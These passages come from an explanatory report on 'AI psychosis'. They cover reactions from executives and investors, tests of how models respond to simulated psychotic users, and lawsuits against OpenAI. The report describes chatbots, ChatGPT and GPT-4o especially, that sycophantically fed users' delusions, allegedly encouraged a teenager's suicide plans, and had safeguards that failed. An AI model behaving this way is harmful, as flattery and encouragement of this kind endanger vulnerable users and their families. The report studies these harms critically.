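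In October 2026, Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and said it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). A year earlier, the group had helped to find GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Three days after the judgment, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the promised alerts had not reached parents. OpenAI also released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. These findings concern a product for minors and are limited evidence about delusions in adults, but they show that announced safeguards do not always work.

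### Executives, investors and sceptics

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was the most senior executive outside OpenAI to take up the subject that summer. In August 2025 he warned on X of growing reports of AI psychosis. The BBC's *Microsoft boss troubled by rise in reports of 'AI psychosis'* quotes him as saying that "seemingly conscious AI" kept him awake at night. He saw "zero evidence" that any AI was conscious, but thought people who perceived it as conscious would believe it really was. He also told the Telegraph that the problem might not be limited to people already at risk of mental illness. Eliezer Yudkowsky had drawn a similar conclusion from Lewis's case, but neither man had data on how many people outside that group were affected.

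David Sacks, an investor and an adviser to President Trump, disagreed. On the All-In podcast of 15 August, he said he had to "call bullshit on the whole concept" and asked whether the complaint was that people were "doing too much research". He compared it to the moral panic over social media and blamed America's mental health crisis on other things. Pressman had also seen signs of a moral panic in July, but he accepted that sycophancy was a real defect. Brooks did think he was doing research, but Sacks's question poorly describes what happened to him.

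The discussion had started with Travis Kalanick, the founder of Uber. On the same podcast on 11 July, four days before Lewis's video, Kalanick had said he was getting "pretty damn close" to breakthroughs in quantum physics by talking to ChatGPT and Grok, which he called "vibe physics". Jason Calacanis, who had worried about Lewis in July, now suggested a "health check" for Kalanick. Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder’s ‘AI Psychosis’* described the suggestion as serious, although its headline calls it poking fun. Kalanick's remarks show optimism about chatbots and physics, which isn't a symptom of illness. By mid-August, the label "AI psychosis" had spread from people in hospital to a businessman who discussed physics with chatbots as a hobby.

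In September, Barclays analysts sent investors a note that cited tests by Tim Hua, an AI safety researcher. Hua had Grok play nine users with worsening symptoms of psychosis and recorded how other models answered. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, and GPT-5 was a "notable improvement" on GPT-4o. In the passage Tangermann quotes in *Financial Experts Concerned That Driving Users Into Psychosis Will Be Bad for AI Investments*, the analysts say only that models need more safety work and that guardrails will hopefully follow. They do not estimate the risk in money, and the suggestion that it could become a financial liability is Tangermann's.

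Altman was still facing questions about individual users in October 2026. A Vanity Fair interviewer asked him about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT for mental health support. An OpenAI publicist interrupted to say, "I'd like to move on." According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Publicist Tells Journalist to 'Move On'* (2026), Altman did discuss the subject and called such questions "some of the hardest" that AI developers face.

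### Programmers borrow the word

In 2026 some well-known people in technology began to say that they had psychosis themselves, meaning that they couldn't stop working with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on a podcast in March that he was in a "state of psychosis of trying to figure out what's possible". He had barely typed a line of code since December. Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, reports that he also went through a "claw psychosis", named after the agent software OpenClaw, in January while he connected an agent to his lights, heating and swimming pool.

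The agent Karpathy calls Dobby really does run his house, so he wasn't describing a false belief. Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, reportedly spoke of "cyber psychosis" and four hours of sleep a night, but the source, AI Productivity's *Karpathy Hasn't Written Code Since December, Calls It 'AI Psychosis'*, is weak.

The software developer Armin Ronacher used the word less cheerfully in a post titled "agent psychosis". Digital Humanities Now's *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes his account of two months of excessive prompting during which he did not sleep. A psychiatrist would take the lost sleep seriously. He had felt great about many of the tools he built, then realised that he didn't use them or that they didn't work. This is closer to the July cases than Karpathy's smart home is, because Ronacher had misjudged what he was making, although he realised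 this by himself.

### In court

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's plans. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) lists claims including wrongful death and negligence. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

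The Times account, published later that month, lends some support to the allegation about warnings, but the warning it documents concerned the HH update of April 2025. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI knew of the problem at the original launch.

Brooks is one of the seven plaintiffs. He alleges in his suit that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years, then changed without warning and drew him into delusions that harmed his finances and reputation. The transcript can prove what ChatGPT wrote to him, but his lawyers will also have to show that the replies caused the harm. Doctors have found that link difficult to establish even with a patient's full medical history.

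Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed some users who were thinking of suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused anyone's delusions.
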